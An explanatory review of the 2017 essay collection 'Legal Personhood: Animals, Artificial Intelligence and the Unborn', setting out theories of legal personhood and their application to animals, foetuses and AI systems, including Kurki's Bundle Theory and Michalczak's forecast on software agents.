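# Legal Personhood: Animals, Artificial Intelligence and the Unborn (2017), edited by Visa Kurki and Tomasz Pietrzykowski

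## The book and the usual legal definition of a person

*Legal Personhood: Animals, Artificial Intelligence and the Unborn*, edited by Visa Kurki and Tomasz Pietrzykowski, is a collection of ten essays on who or what counts as a person in law. A legal person is an entity that a legal system treats as a person, such as a born human being or a company. The book's main dispute is about what that status consists of. Kurki is a legal philosopher at the University of Helsinki, and Pietrzykowski teaches legal theory at the University of Silesia in Katowice, Poland. Springer published the 158-page book in March 2017 as volume 119 of its Law and Philosophy Library. At the time, it was disputed whether the three candidates in the subtitle were legal persons.

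According to Kurki and Pietrzykowski, the theory of legal personhood had been a side topic in jurisprudence for at least fifty years when several practical disputes revived it. Animal-rights activists were asking courts to recognise some animals as persons, and in 2014 an Argentine court had ruled that an orang-utan in a Buenos Aires zoo was a non-human person. Driverless cars raised the question of whether a car could have limited legal personality and so be liable for the damage it caused. The dispute over the status of the foetus was older and tied to abortion, and it has grown since the book came out. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, reports a count of thirty-six American bills to make foetuses legal persons since the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, and that at least six have passed. The editors' stated aim, quoted in Wookey's (2018) review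 of the book, was to "problematize the assumptions that underlie the Western legal doctrines of personhood".

The ten chapters fall into three parts.

| Part | Author | Chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the Legal Person | Bartosz Brożek | The Troublesome "Person" |
| | Ngaire Naffine | Legal Persons as Abstractions: The Extrapolation of Persons from the Male Case |
| | Susanna Lindroos-Hovinheimo | Private Selves: An Analysis of Legal Individualism |
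| Persons, Animals and Machines | Tomasz Pietrzykowski | The Idea of Non-personal Subjects of Law |
| | Visa Kurki | Why Things Can Hold Rights: Reconceptualizing the Legal Person |
| | Rafał Michalczak | Animals' Race Against the Machines |
| Humanity, Personhood and Bioethics | Laura Palazzani | Person and Human Being in Bioethics and Biolaw |
| | Denis Franco Silva | From Human to Person: Detaching Personhood from Human Nature |
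| | Ana Paula Barbosa-Fohrmann and Gustavo Augusto Ferreira Barreto | Are Human Beings with Extreme Mental Disabilities and Animals Comparable? |
| | Agnieszka Bielska-Brodziak and Aneta Gawlik | Is Sex Essential for Personhood? |

### The usual definition and its versions

An adult, a baby and a company are all legal persons. Lawyers call the adult and the baby natural persons and the company an artificial or juristic person. The adult can buy a house, sign a contract, sue a negligent builder and go to prison for fraud. The baby can also own a house and be a party to a lawsuit, but a parent or guardian has to sign and sue on the baby's behalf, and no court will convict the baby of a crime. The company can own property, sign contracts and sue, but it acts only through the people who run it. A dog is not a legal person in a typical Western legal system, even where a statute forbids people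 to beat it.

On the usual account, the adult, the baby and the company are all legal persons because each has legal rights or duties. The American jurist John Chipman Gray wrote in 1909 that a person, in the technical legal sense, is "a subject of legal rights and duties", and Liebman finds that this is still the predominant definition. In *Why Things Can Hold Rights*, his chapter in the 2017 book, Kurki argues against this view, which he calls the legal-persons-as-right-holders view. He later renamed it the Orthodox View.

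Under this definition, calling something a legal person means only that it has some right or duty, without specifying which. The definition also doesn't restrict what can qualify. Gray was willing to discuss gods, animals and inanimate objects as persons because some legal systems had given them rights or imposed duties on them.

The wording varies, however, and Kurki (2023), a later short book also called *Legal Personhood*, sorts the variants. The rights-or-duties version requires only a single right or duty, while the rights-and-duties version requires both. On the capacity-for-rights version, which dominates in the civil-law countries of continental Europe, an entity is a person if the legal system treats it as a potential holder of rights, whether or not it holds any yet. "Capacity" here means a legal status, not mental ability. Under the German Civil Code, every human being acquires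 it at the completion of birth. Enslaved people in the American South before the Civil War lacked it, which is why they could not make enforceable contracts. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen offered a further variant, distinguishing the flesh-and-blood human being from the legal person, which is simply the set of rights and duties that jurists attribute to that human being.

Kurki objects that the capacity version comes from private law (the law of contracts, property and compensation) and works poorly elsewhere. A woman might be able to own property and make contracts while anyone may hit or kill her without consequence. She would have the capacity for rights that private law requires, but it would still be strange to call her a legal person. A legislator could protect her from murder just by making it a crime to kill her, without first declaring that she "can hold rights within criminal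 law".

### The chimpanzee ruling of 2014

Kurki's 2017 chapter cites, in its opening notes, a case decided by the difference between "or" and "and". The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American organisation that litigates for animals, petitioned the New York courts for a writ of habeas corpus on behalf of Tommy, a chimpanzee whose owners kept him on their property in Gloversville. Habeas corpus is a common-law remedy by which a "person" can challenge an unlawful detention. The organisation did not allege that the owners had broken any animal-welfare statute. It submitted expert affidavits that chimpanzees are autonomous and self-aware, and argued that this should make Tommy a person for the purposes of the writ.

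Five appeal judges unanimously refused to grant a writ of habeas corpus for a chimpanzee. Writing for them in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, Peters (2014) noted that no court had ever granted the writ to a nonhuman, but conceded that this did not settle the case, because the writ is flexible. They refused because "legal personhood has consistently been defined in terms of both rights and duties." On this reasoning, society extends rights in return for the acceptance of responsibilities, and companies are persons because they too bear duties. The court concluded that chimpanzees cannot bear duties and so cannot have the right to liberty that the writ protects.

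The authorities for that definition are weaker than the opinion suggests. Peters cites Gray for the phrase "rights and duties", but Liebman points out that Gray says on the same page that someone with rights and no duties is also a person. The opinion also quotes, from *Black's Law Dictionary*, the jurist John Salmond's statement that a person is any being capable of "rights and duties". In the 1924 edition of Salmond that Liebman quotes, the sentence has "or" instead of "and". The project's lawyer, Wise, called the requirement of duties unprecedented in *A New York Appellate Court Takes a First Swing at Chimpanzee Personhood*.

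A baby has no legal responsibilities either. Peters addresses this in a footnote, saying that some humans are less able than others to bear duties, but that human beings collectively have that ability and nothing in the decision limits their rights. Liebman calls such rulings internally inconsistent, and the footnote does add a test that is missing from the definition the court quoted. If a baby qualifies because most members of its species can bear duties, its status depends on its kind rather than on whether it holds rights and duties itself.

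The rights-or-duties version would have removed the court's stated reason for ruling against Tommy, but his lawyers would still have had to show that he held, or ought to hold, the right to liberty in particular. Still, the ruling affected later cases. According to the Nonhuman Rights Project, a New York trial court considered itself bound by it in 2015 when hearing a petition for two other chimpanzees, Hercules and Leo. A Connecticut court applied the same requirement of duties to elephants in 2019, and the Colorado Supreme Court rejected a petition for another group of elephants in 2025.

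### What it takes to hold a right

Every version of the definition depends on what "right" means. Most modern discussion of rights starts from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who noticed that lawyers use the word for different things. Sometimes it means only that an act is permitted. Jane has a "right" in this sense to look at her neighbour's garden, but the neighbour may put up a tall fence. A claim-right is stronger because someone else has a corresponding duty.

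Kurki illustrates the two main theories of claim-rights with an example in which Maria owes Ali money. Everyone agrees that Ali has a claim-right, since Maria has a duty to pay him. According to the will theory, he has it because he controls Maria's duty and can either demand payment or release her from the debt. According to the interest theory, he has it because Maria's duty serves his interests, since receiving money is normally good for him.

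The two theories give the same result if Ali is a competent adult, but differ if he is a baby. Payment is still good for him, so he still has the right on the interest theory. He can neither demand payment nor waive it, so he has no right on the will theory, although a guardian may be able to do these things in his name. Likewise, a dog has an interest in not suffering, so an interest theorist can say that a law against cruelty already gives it a right, while many will theorists would deny that a dog can have rights.

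If a legal person is anything that holds rights or duties, either theory of rights changes who counts as one. The interest theory seems to include dogs, which judges do not regard as persons, and even the chimpanzee Tommy, since New York already made it a crime to torture him. The will theory seems to exclude babies, whom everyone regards as persons. In his chapter of the 2017 book, Kurki bases his case on this mismatch and proposes that legal personhood comes in degrees.

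### Where the division into persons and things comes from

The usual definition generally comes with a larger claim, that everything is either a person or a thing and nothing is both. Lawyers often trace this dualism to ancient Rome. Pietrzykowski himself did so in *New Approaches to the Personhood in Law* (Pietrzykowski and Stancioli 2016), which dates it at least to the Roman jurists but also stresses how much the category of persons has changed since.

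Kurki thinks the claim of Roman origin is probably mistaken. His chapter in the book covers some of this history, and his article *Animals, Slaves, and Corporations*, published the same year, covers it at length. The Roman jurist Gaius did divide his textbook, the *Institutes* of about 160 AD, into the law of persons, of things and of actions, but this was a way of arranging rules for students. The law of persons dealt with differences of status: free or slave, Roman or foreigner, head of a family or under someone else's power. Slaves appear under both persons and things, and Gaius never denies that they are persons.

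The strict division between persons and things took shape some fourteen centuries later. Hugues Doneau (1527–91), a French law professor who wanted to systematize Roman law, made *persona* a technical term for an individual with a positive standing as to liberty, citizenship and family. The German jurist Hermann Vultejus then distinguished human beings from persons, whom he defined as human beings with civil standing, and seems to have been the first to conclude that slaves were not persons. In the seventeenth century, Hugo Grotius described law as holding between persons and extending over things. Leibniz treated persons as the subjects of rights and things as their objects, though he allowed exceptions, such as a bridle left to a horse in a will. Kant gave the division its moral weight by assigning dignity to persons and only a price to things.

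In the nineteenth century Friedrich Carl von Savigny, the leading German jurist of his day, equated legal personality with the capacity to hold rights and introduced the word *Rechtssubjekt*, "subject of law", as a synonym for a legal person. John Austin, who had studied in Bonn, brought these ideas into English in lectures he began giving in London in 1829. He did not accept all of them, and used "person" for any human being, including slaves.

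Kurki's reading of Gaius is probable rather than certain, as he acknowledges. The age of an idea does not settle whether it is good, but the history does weaken the argument that law could hardly do without the strict division because it has always had it.

### Three chapters on the concept of a person

Brożek's opening chapter examines the word "person". It draws on the bioethicist H. Tristram Engelhardt, who separated being human from being a person. In a review of *Legal Personhood*, Zibner (2018) identifies humanity, consciousness and psychology as the criteria the chapter examines. Brożek ends by advising that anyone who uses the concept must "bear in mind its many dimensions", as quoted by Wookey.

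In an earlier essay, *The Notion of the Person in Bioethical Debates*, Brożek (2014) criticises a familiar argument: one should not kill a person; X is a person; so one should not kill X, where X might be an unborn child or a terminally ill patient who has asked to die. He objects that it is unclear what the premises state, and that the notion of a person in them turns out to be ambiguous, arbitrary or redundant. If "person" means a moral agent in one premise and a living human in the other, the conclusion does not follow. If the speaker simply stipulates a meaning, the conclusion rests entirely on that stipulation. If "person" just means a being that one should not kill, the word could be dropped. The argument in Tommy's case has the same form, with "persons may challenge their detention" as the first premise.

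Naffine, an Australian legal theorist, asks whom lawyers have in mind when they speak of a person in the abstract. The usual legal definition of a person doesn't mention sex and looks neutral. In her chapter, as Zibner summarises it, she observes that lawyers tend to picture individuals as mental and physical units, and asks whether one universal model is enough when gender is considered. Her subtitle describes the model as an extrapolation from the male case. In 2011 she had written more bluntly that "it is a man who forms the automatic idea of a person", and that sex and personhood tend to be compatible legal concepts for men but not for women.

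Naffine's view has plenty of historical support. Under the English doctrine of coverture, a wife's legal status largely disappeared into her husband's, and in 1894 the United States Supreme Court let state courts read the word "person" as excluding women. These cases show that men were once the standard, but whether they still are, under statutes that no longer say so, has to be argued from present-day law. If Naffine is right, the difficulty extends beyond women. Tommy's lawyers argued that he was like existing persons and stressed his autonomy and self-determination, a comparison on which a baby would also do badly.

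Naffine also drew a distinction between realists and legalists, in her earlier book *Law's Meaning of Life* (2009), that much of the later literature uses. Realists hold that legal personhood should reflect what a being is by nature, whether the feature that counts is reason, sentience or the sanctity of human life. Legalists hold that the person is a construct of law, so a being's ability to think or feel has no direct bearing on whether it is one. Kelsen is a legalist, and Liebman notes that the Orthodox View largely overlaps with this position. Campaigners for animal personhood are usually realists, and so are many of their opponents, who choose a different feature.

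In his 2023 book, Kurki finds the distinction useful but too coarse, because it doesn't separate who *can* be a legal person from who *should* be. A lawyer might well think that a parliament could make anything a legal person but should do so only for beings that matter morally.

Lindroos-Hovinheimo, a Finnish legal scholar, begins her chapter with a similar contrast, between the person as a legal artifice and the person as a God-given nature. She then turns to European Union privacy and data-protection law, where, on Zibner's account, she ties legal personhood closely to individuality and privacy. She examines the kind of individual that privacy rules take for granted, not whether the law should recognize new kinds of persons. Her book *Private Selves*, published four years later, goes further and adopts the hypothesis that no subject exists before the social, economic, political and legal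 conditions that produce it. On that view, the private individual is partly a product of the rules written to protect him or her. This adds to the legalist's claim that lawmakers decide which beings get the status of a person, because it suggests that law also helps to form those beings.

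## Three answers to who or what can be a legal person

### Kurki's test of the usual definition

Most lawyers agree that a newborn baby is a legal person and that a foetus or a dog is not. They usually describe slaves in the American South before the Civil War as nonpersons. In *Why Things Can Hold Rights*, Kurki uses these shared judgements to test the usual definition, which says that holding a right is enough to make something a legal person. If the definition is correct, the beings that hold rights should be the ones that lawyers count as persons.

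Many countries forbid certain forms of abortion, so doctors there have duties that serve the foetus's interests. On the interest theory, that is enough to give the foetus rights. If right-holders are legal persons, the foetus is already a legal person. By the same reasoning, so is a dog protected by a cruelty law, and so were slaves, whom Southern law protected from some maltreatment. Kurki relies on the philosopher Matthew Kramer's version of the theory, in which sentient beings are the main right-holders. Kurki adds in a note to *Why Things Can Hold Rights* that sentience doesn't settle how much protection a being should get. Even if a foetus is sentient in the last three months, there may be moral grounds for ending the pregnancy.

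The will theory gives different wrong answers. It implies that babies have no rights and are not legal persons, because they can't control anyone's duties. The theory does exclude foetuses and dogs, as most lawyers would. But Kurki points out in his 2023 book that slaves could appeal against criminal convictions, which he counts as a right under the will theory. Slaves but not babies would then be legal persons, which is the reverse of the usual view.

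Bringing in duties doesn't solve the problem. Babies have no legal duties, but slaves did, since Southern courts convicted them of crimes. The philosopher John Rawls wrote that slaves do not count as capable of having duties, but Kurki notes that Rawls cited on the same page a book by Orlando Patterson that rebuts this claim.

The test shows that the usual definition, a modern theory of rights, and the common judgements about who is a person cannot all be true. It doesn't show which to give up. One could accept that slaves were legal persons whom the law treated terribly. One could also narrow the theory of rights. Joseph Raz, another interest theorist, denied that animals have rights because he thought they lack ultimate value. That would explain why the dog is not a legal person, but it wouldn't explain why the slave was not one. Or one could count only fundamental rights, as the legal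 scholar Raffael Fasel has proposed. Kurki gives up the definition instead. Slaves are his best evidence, because the definition allows only a yes or a no, and neither answer fits a human being whom owners could sell and courts could put on trial.

### The incidents of legal personhood

Kurki concludes in the 2017 chapter that legal personhood comes in degrees and, like ownership, is made up of legal positions called "incidents". The owner of a house can normally live in it, let it, sell it and leave it in a will. An owner who lets the house can't live there during the tenancy but still owns it. Similarly, a being can have some incidents of personhood and lack others. Kurki later called this the Bundle Theory. The list below is the fuller version from his 2019 and 2023 books.

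| Passive incidents | Active incidents |
|---|---|
| Protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity | Power to use the other incidents without a representative, for example by making contracts |
| Ability to benefit from special rights, such as those under a contract | Legal responsibility, for example for crimes and for damage |
| Ability to own property | |
| Protection from being owned | |
| Standing to sue | |
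| Status as the victim of a crime | |
| Ability to suffer harm that the law recognises and compensates | |

An infant has all the passive incidents and none of the active ones. A child gains active incidents gradually, and Kurki illustrates this with Finland's law on religious affiliation. A child's custodians choose her affiliation while she is under 12. From 12, they need her written consent to change it. From 15, she can join or leave a religious community if they consent in writing, and as an adult she decides alone.

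Slaves had a very different set of incidents. Other people owned them, courts did not enforce their contracts, and the law protected them only weakly. Yet they were responsible for their crimes, which is an active incident that no infant has. "A matter of degree" is therefore slightly misleading, since it suggests a single scale, when slaves and infants each had something the other lacked.

A protected animal has few of the things on the list. It has some protection from cruelty, but people can own it, and it can't own anything or be a party to a contract or a lawsuit. One exception came in 2014, when the Oregon Supreme Court ruled that each neglected animal was a separate victim, so a man could be guilty of 20 counts of neglect rather than one. The court vacated the ruling the following year on procedural grounds.

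A foetus has a few incidents of legal personhood, some of which depend on its birth. If a father dies before his child is born, the child can inherit from him only if it is born alive. Some legal systems go further. Pietrzykowski (2023) observes in *Foundations of Animal Law* that an unborn child can be the victim of a crime or a civil wrong in Polish law. The personhood amendments proposed in some American states would add more rights, often from conception.

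The theory describes all four cases better than a simple yes or no, but it leaves open how many incidents are enough for legal personhood, and Kurki accepts that the boundary is vague. A judge who has to decide whether the word "person" in a statute covers a foetus will get little help from a list of the incidents foetuses already have. Kurki answers that legal personhood is mostly a conclusion lawyers draw from the rules and only sometimes a reason for applying them. In the case of the chimpanzee Tommy, for example, the judges could have asked directly whether the law should protect his liberty and let someone sue on his behalf.

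In later work, Kurki also thinks that a legislature cannot make just anything a legal person. He asks whether a law could make a legal person of a sip of coffee he took at 5.35 pm on 26 June 2022, and finds it hard to see what such a law would mean. In his view, a being can have the passive incidents of legal personhood only if things can go well or badly for it, and to have the active ones it must also be able to act rationally. His argument rules out far more than Gray's definition did.

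### Pietrzykowski's third category

On Kurki's account, a dog can have rights without being a person. He now calls anything with rights or duties a "legal subject", and Pietrzykowski partly inspired his distinction between legal subjects and legal persons. Pietrzykowski's chapter in the 2017 book proposes a separate legal category, non-personal subjects of law, for beings that have rights but are not persons. Wookey quotes him as calling the division into persons and things "far too crude" for present and future ethical problems.

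Pietrzykowski explains his reasons more fully in his 2023 book. The law treats human beings as persons on moral grounds, because of their dignity, and companies as persons on practical grounds, because this helps people work together. Animals fit neither model. The case for protecting them is moral, but they can't perform duties or use most of the rights that human beings have. Treating them like companies wouldn't make sense either, because companies exist to help people pursue their goals, while animal protection limits what people may do. But animals can suffer, so he thinks it is also wrong to classify them as things.

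Poland has already tried taking animals out of the category of things without giving them a new one. Since 1997, an animal "is not a thing" under its Animal Protection Act, but the same article applies the rules about things wherever the Act has no special rule. According to the IACL-AIDC Blog's *Constitutional protection of property and dereification of animals*, people in Poland can still treat animals as property in practice, for example by trading in them.

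A non-personal subject must be sentient, meaning that its life can go better or worse from its own point of view. Pietrzykowski includes all vertebrates, and probably octopuses and other cephalopods, but not insects, for which he sees no evidence of pleasant or unpleasant experience. Personhood requires more than sentience, and here he draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that a person has desires about his or her own desires, like a smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes not to want it. A few species, such as chimpanzees, dolphins and elephants, may come close to this. Elżanowski and Pietrzykowski (2013), in *Zwierzęta jako nieosobowe podmioty prawa* ("Animals as non-personal subjects of law"), even suggested that the law might treat great apes as persons, with some limitations.

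A non-personal subject has only one right, to have its interests taken into account. Anyone making a decision that could substantially affect the animal, including a legislator, has to consider its vital interests, though other interests may outweigh them. In the 2023 book Pietrzykowski adds that authorised representatives should be able to go to court for the animal, and that courts should use the principle of proportionality to review how the interests were weighed. European courts already use this principle when legal interests conflict. They usually ask whether a measure has a legitimate aim, whether it would achieve that aim, whether something less harmful would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the harm.

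Suppose a company wants to put a new floor cleaner into rabbits' eyes to see whether it would injure people. Preventing injuries is a legitimate aim, and the test may well help. But if a test on cultured cells would be just as reliable, the court would reject the experiment without having to decide how much a rabbit matters compared with a human being. If there is no alternative, the court has to compare the rabbits' pain with the value of one more floor cleaner, and it might still forbid the test. It would probably allow the test if the product were a vaccine against a deadly disease. By contrast, the law forbids experiments on people who have not consented, however useful the results would be.

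### How much the single right protects

A right that other interests can always outweigh is weaker than a ban, but it could still change some outcomes. With Pietrzykowski's right, Tommy's lawyers could have asked a court whether anything justified keeping him as his owners did, without first arguing that he was a person. Courts also weigh many human rights, including privacy and free speech, against other interests, and few people consider those rights worthless. However, non-personal subjects would have no absolute protections, while human beings have some, such as the ban on torture.

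So the outcome depends almost entirely on how much weight judges give to an animal's interests. This matters most for farming. Many people can eat well without meat from intensive farms, so a strict court might find that much of this farming fails the test, while a court that cared more about custom and cheap food could approve nearly all of it. In his Polish book *Ludzkie niezbyt ludzkie*, Pietrzykowski defends keeping a minimal preference for human beings in the law. McConnell, in *When Is it Right to Speak of Animal Rights?*, warns that some common arguments for giving animals legal rights may strengthen the exploitation they are meant to end. This would happen if a court weighed the interests of farm animals but always ruled for the farmer, because it would be approving practices that now continue without any such hearing.

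### Human nature and mental capacity

Pietrzykowski defines persons partly by what their minds can do. Laura Palazzani, an Italian philosopher of law, rejects this approach in her chapter. She uses "personism" for theories that separate persons from human beings. Under these theories, a human being becomes a person some time after fertilisation and may stop being one before death. In Engelhardt's libertarian version, for example, only those who can give or refuse consent are persons in the strict sense. Palazzani defends "personalism", the view that every human being is a person because every human being has a rational nature. In her view, someone who can't reason still has that nature, and nobody acquires or loses it by degrees.

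An adult under general anaesthetic can't reason or consent either, and nobody thinks she has stopped being a person. This seems to support Palazzani. A personist can reply that the patient already has a mind, with memories and plans, that will work again when she wakes up, whereas an embryo has never had one. To answer that, Palazzani needs her claim that a rational nature is present before the abilities that express it. Readers who don't share her metaphysics have little reason to accept that claim.

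Kurki says that personhood comes in degrees and Palazzani denies it, but he is describing a legal status, while she is describing what human beings are. She could agree that slaves had only a few of the incidents of legal personhood and call that an injustice. Their disagreement is about what the law ought to do. In an earlier article, *The concept of person between bioethics and biolaw* (2004), Palazzani argued that the law should not be neutral and should give strong rights to every human being from conception to death.

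Denis Franco Silva takes almost the opposite view. In the abstract of *From Human to Person: Detaching Personhood from Human Nature*, Silva sets out to criticise theories based on human nature and to treat "person" as a concept of value that does not depend on any particular account of what exists. Zibner writes in a review that Silva appeals to the crucial role of human nature and warns against depersonalisation, which contradicts the abstract and hardly fits the title. The abstract is better evidence of Silva's thesis than a reviewer's short summary, and Zibner may have mistaken a view Silva criticises for Silva's own.

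Silva also points out that lawyers raise many objections to making nonhuman beings persons but don't raise them against companies. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* the United States Supreme Court even accepted a for-profit company's claim of religious belief. This is a fair point against anyone who says that only human beings can be persons in law, but it is less effective against Pietrzykowski, who thinks that companies and human beings are persons for different reasons. If personhood depends on what people value, as Silva's approach implies, then people with bad values could exclude some human beings, and Silva cannot appeal to the nature of those excluded to show that this is wrong.

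Barbosa-Fohrmann and Barreto (2017), in *Are Human Beings with Extreme Mental Disabilities and Animals Comparable?*, discuss the people whom theories of mental capacity are most likely to exclude, such as those with Alzheimer's disease or in a persistent vegetative state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* explains that philosophers often return to such cases because, if it is wrong to experiment on human beings who lack self-consciousness and practical reason, then the lack of these abilities can't by itself justify experiments on animals. The philosopher Peter Singer, who defines a person as a rational and self-aware being, concludes that being human can't justify treating these human beings differently from animals either.

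Barbosa-Fohrmann and Barreto reply with an unusually inclusive reading of Kant. Some Kant scholars think his theory implies that young children and people with severe mental impairments are not persons, but they argue that all human beings are born with a latent autonomy, which they may or may not be able to develop and show. They also reject Derek Parfit's view that being the same person over time depends on psychological links such as memory. A woman with advanced Alzheimer's may be very unlike her earlier self, but on their view she is still the same individual. Their argument rests partly on biology, but they also say that these patients share meaningful experiences with other people in a way that animals cannot, and they would accept intelligent aliens as persons if the aliens could share such experiences.

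The claim about shared experience is doubtful, because many people have a closer relationship with a dog than anyone can have with a patient who never responds. Latent autonomy is the stronger part of the argument, but it's hard to see why it should begin at birth. The authors say in a note that their argument does not cover foetuses or anencephalic children, who are born without much of the brain, and that these cases would need other arguments. But the jurist Jörg Neuner, whom Kurki cites, concluded that anencephalic infants are already full legal persons in German law. For people with disabilities, the main legal dispute now concerns the active incidents. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to support them in making their own decisions and not to appoint someone else to decide for them.

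The last chapter, by Agnieszka Bielska-Brodziak and Aneta Gawlik, examines how Polish law assigns a legal sex to people whose bodies are not clearly male or female, and the problems they would face without a birth certificate.

### The unborn

The three approaches conflict most sharply over the unborn. If a country were debating its abortion law, Kurki would first ask which incidents of legal personhood the law already gives an embryo at six weeks and a foetus at thirty-two weeks. The foetus may have some rights on the interest theory, but that doesn't make it a natural person, and a legislature could protect it further without declaring it one. His theory is compatible with a strict or a liberal abortion law because it describes what legal personhood is and leaves open who should have it.

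Pietrzykowski designed his category mainly for animals, and he has argued elsewhere for different criteria for human beings. If his test of sentience applied here, the embryo at six weeks would have no interests. The foetus at thirty-two weeks probably would have some, and the law would have to weigh them against the woman's. Her interests could still prevail, as human interests often would over the rabbits'.

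Palazzani would reject both the distinction between the two stages and the weighing. In her view, the embryo is already a person at six weeks and has the same dignity as the woman carrying it. Barbosa-Fohrmann and Barreto defend human nature almost as firmly, but they leave the unborn out of their argument.

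## How the theories apply to AI systems

### The race between animals and machines

Rafał Michalczak's *Animals' Race Against the Machines* is the only chapter of the 2017 book that is mainly about AI. It predicts that the law will recognise software agents as persons before it recognises animals. A software agent is a computer program that acts on its own within a task, such as trading shares. In a passage that Wookey quotes, Michalczak writes that such agents "will be the first beings widely recognised as new legal subjects".

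Michalczak expects software agents to gain legal personhood before animals do, although he finds the arguments for animal rights more convincing and better grounded in ethics. Philosophers have also argued for making machines persons, but only if the machines are intelligent enough, and in 2017 he thought none were. He expects lawmakers to decide according to what is efficient for human beings. Stronger rights for animals would mostly require people to give up things such as cheap meat, while making a program a legal person might save its owner money.

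According to Zibner, Michalczak's chapter ends with two scenarios for how this could happen, one in wartime and one in peacetime trading. Michalczak's sources include a book by the roboticist Ronald Arkin on governing lethal robots and a *Financial Times* article on high-frequency trading. An autonomous weapon might kill a civilian when no soldier chose the target, leaving it unclear who should answer for the death. A trading program makes deals faster than any employee could check them. If the program had its own money and debts, its owner could limit the possible losses, and other traders would know how much they could recover. The trading scenario is more plausible because both sides of a deal might want the arrangement, while a dead civilian's family would gain little from being able to blame a robot.

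Michalczak also argues that defenders of animals and nature should welcome the result. Some of them think that all living things matter morally, and others include whole ecosystems. Supporters of "infocentric" ethics think that what matters is information processing, whether in a brain or a computer. Both groups reject the idea that only human beings count, and Michalczak thinks that "every crack in the system" would help them both, even though defenders of nature might be expected to oppose infocentric ethics.

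This is less convincing than the forecast. Companies have been legal persons for centuries, also because this was useful to human beings, and their status has done little for animals. A software agent with no human beings behind it would be a somewhat better precedent. But a legislature that made it a person to save money would not have accepted any moral argument for protecting a chimpanzee.

### What legal systems have done since

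AI personhood had political support when the book came out. A month earlier, in February 2017, the European Parliament had asked the European Commission to consider creating a special legal status for robots in the long run, so that the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". In April 2018 more than 150 experts objected in an open letter, arguing that a robot with the legal status of a natural person would acquire human rights, and that a company's legal status presupposes human beings who direct it. An expert group advising the Commission concluded in 2019 that liability law did not require AI systems to have legal personality.

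By late 2026 Michalczak's forecast had not come true. Alexander, Simon and Pinard found in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) that AI systems are objects, not subjects, wherever the law has ruled on the matter. American and British courts refused to let the computer scientist Stephen Thaler name his AI system as the inventor on a patent, because only a human being can be an inventor. Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference in October 2017 that it had made a humanoid robot called Sophia a citizen, but this was a gesture, not a general change in the law. In June 2026, Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* still treated AI personhood as a proposal and argued against it.

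Animals have had slightly more success than AI systems in gaining legal recognition. In November 2016 an Argentine judge declared Cecilia, a chimpanzee in a zoo in Mendoza, a non-human legal person and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil. In 2022 Ecuador's Constitutional Court ruled, in a case about a woolly monkey named Estrellita, that individual wild animals can hold rights. The same year, New York's highest court voted five to two against freeing an elephant named Happy. In 2023 Kurki described the animals' victories as "relatively limited" and AI personhood as "still mostly a theoretical idea".

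Some American states have since ruled out both. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. In 2023 North Dakota excluded the same four groups from its definition of a person. In 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising personhood in AI, animals, plants or bodies of water, among other things. These laws count against Michalczak's hope that personhood for machines would help animals and nature, since legislators who were worried about one kind of new person excluded the others too.

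The forecast could still come true, because the economic reasons behind it remain. So far, though, businesses have had little need for a new kind of legal person. A bank that wants to limit its losses from a trading program can already set up a subsidiary and let the program run it.

### Kurki's three contexts

Kurki's chapter in the 2017 book sets out his Bundle Theory, on which legal personhood is a bundle of separable legal positions, or incidents. The chapter doesn't work out how the theory applies to AI, but Kurki does so in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019). There he tries to separate three questions that are often conflated in debates about the subject, and doesn't argue for or against making AI systems legal persons.

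On Kurki's account, people can owe duties to an AI system if it matters for its own sake, or, in his terms, has "ultimate value". Such a system could be a passive legal person, with a status like that of an infant. Kurki imagines a country where people come to believe that humanoid household robots feel pain, and the legislature passes a Robot Welfare Act that forbids some especially gratuitous acts of cruelty to them. If the robots do have ultimate value, the Act gives them rights on the interest theory.

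Under the Orthodox View, the robots would now be persons. Kurki doubts this, as he doubts that animals and slaves with similar protection are persons, because a family could still buy a robot, sell it, or switch it off for good. He thinks the robots would probably be legal persons if nobody could own them and the law protected them much more widely, for example by treating an attempt to shut one down as attempted homicide. If the legislature was wrong and the robots feel nothing, they have no interests for the Act to serve.

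The question of responsibility is whether an AI system could itself be liable for a crime or for damage. Such liability might be needed even if designers could build systems that always obey the law, and Kurki gives three reasons. Some designers would refuse to build them that way, a system could be mistaken about what the law requires, and breaking a legal duty is sometimes better for everyone. To illustrate the third, he imagines a small hotel that has booked one of its three suites to a family of four when a family of twelve asks for the whole building. The owner can't reach the first family, so he moves them to a hotel across the road at a 30 per cent discount. He has broken a contract, but everyone is better off, and the maker of an AI hotel manager might well want it to do the same.

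Kurki argues that punishment could deter an AI even if it can't suffer. For example, an AI trader might aim to make as much money as possible and factor in the chance of getting caught when it considers insider trading. A large enough fine would make the crime unprofitable on average, though the AI would have to own property to pay the fine. The threat of being disabled could also work, even on a system with no wish to survive, because it can't reach its goal once it is switched off.

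This argument works only for systems that respond to legal penalties in this way. Designers might also be less careful if the law punished their machines instead of them. Kurki answers that the law can hold both responsible. He points out that designers often can't predict what a learning system will do, and compares AI liability to the criminal liability of slaves in the American South, which protected slave owners as well as third parties.

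Kurki thinks an AI system wouldn't need to have experiences to own property, make contracts and sue for commercial purposes. A supplier who signs a contract with it needs to know only that it will adjust its behaviour to what it has agreed. An AI system could therefore be an independent commercial actor without anyone accepting that it matters morally.

### Two scales for commercial AI

Lawyers usually say that commercial AI can be a tool, a representative of someone else, or a legal person. Kurki finds this too simple because it combines two things that can vary separately. He replaces it with two scales, each with three levels.

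| Level | How separate the AI's assets are from its owner's | How independently the AI acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unity: everything belongs to the owner | Assimilation: whatever the AI does counts as the owner's act |
| 2 | Partial separation: the AI controls separate assets, but the owner can end the arrangement | Dependency: someone can, for example, cancel the AI's contracts afterwards |
| 3 | Total separation: the assets are completely separate, and nobody can end the arrangement | Independence: nobody supervises what the AI does |

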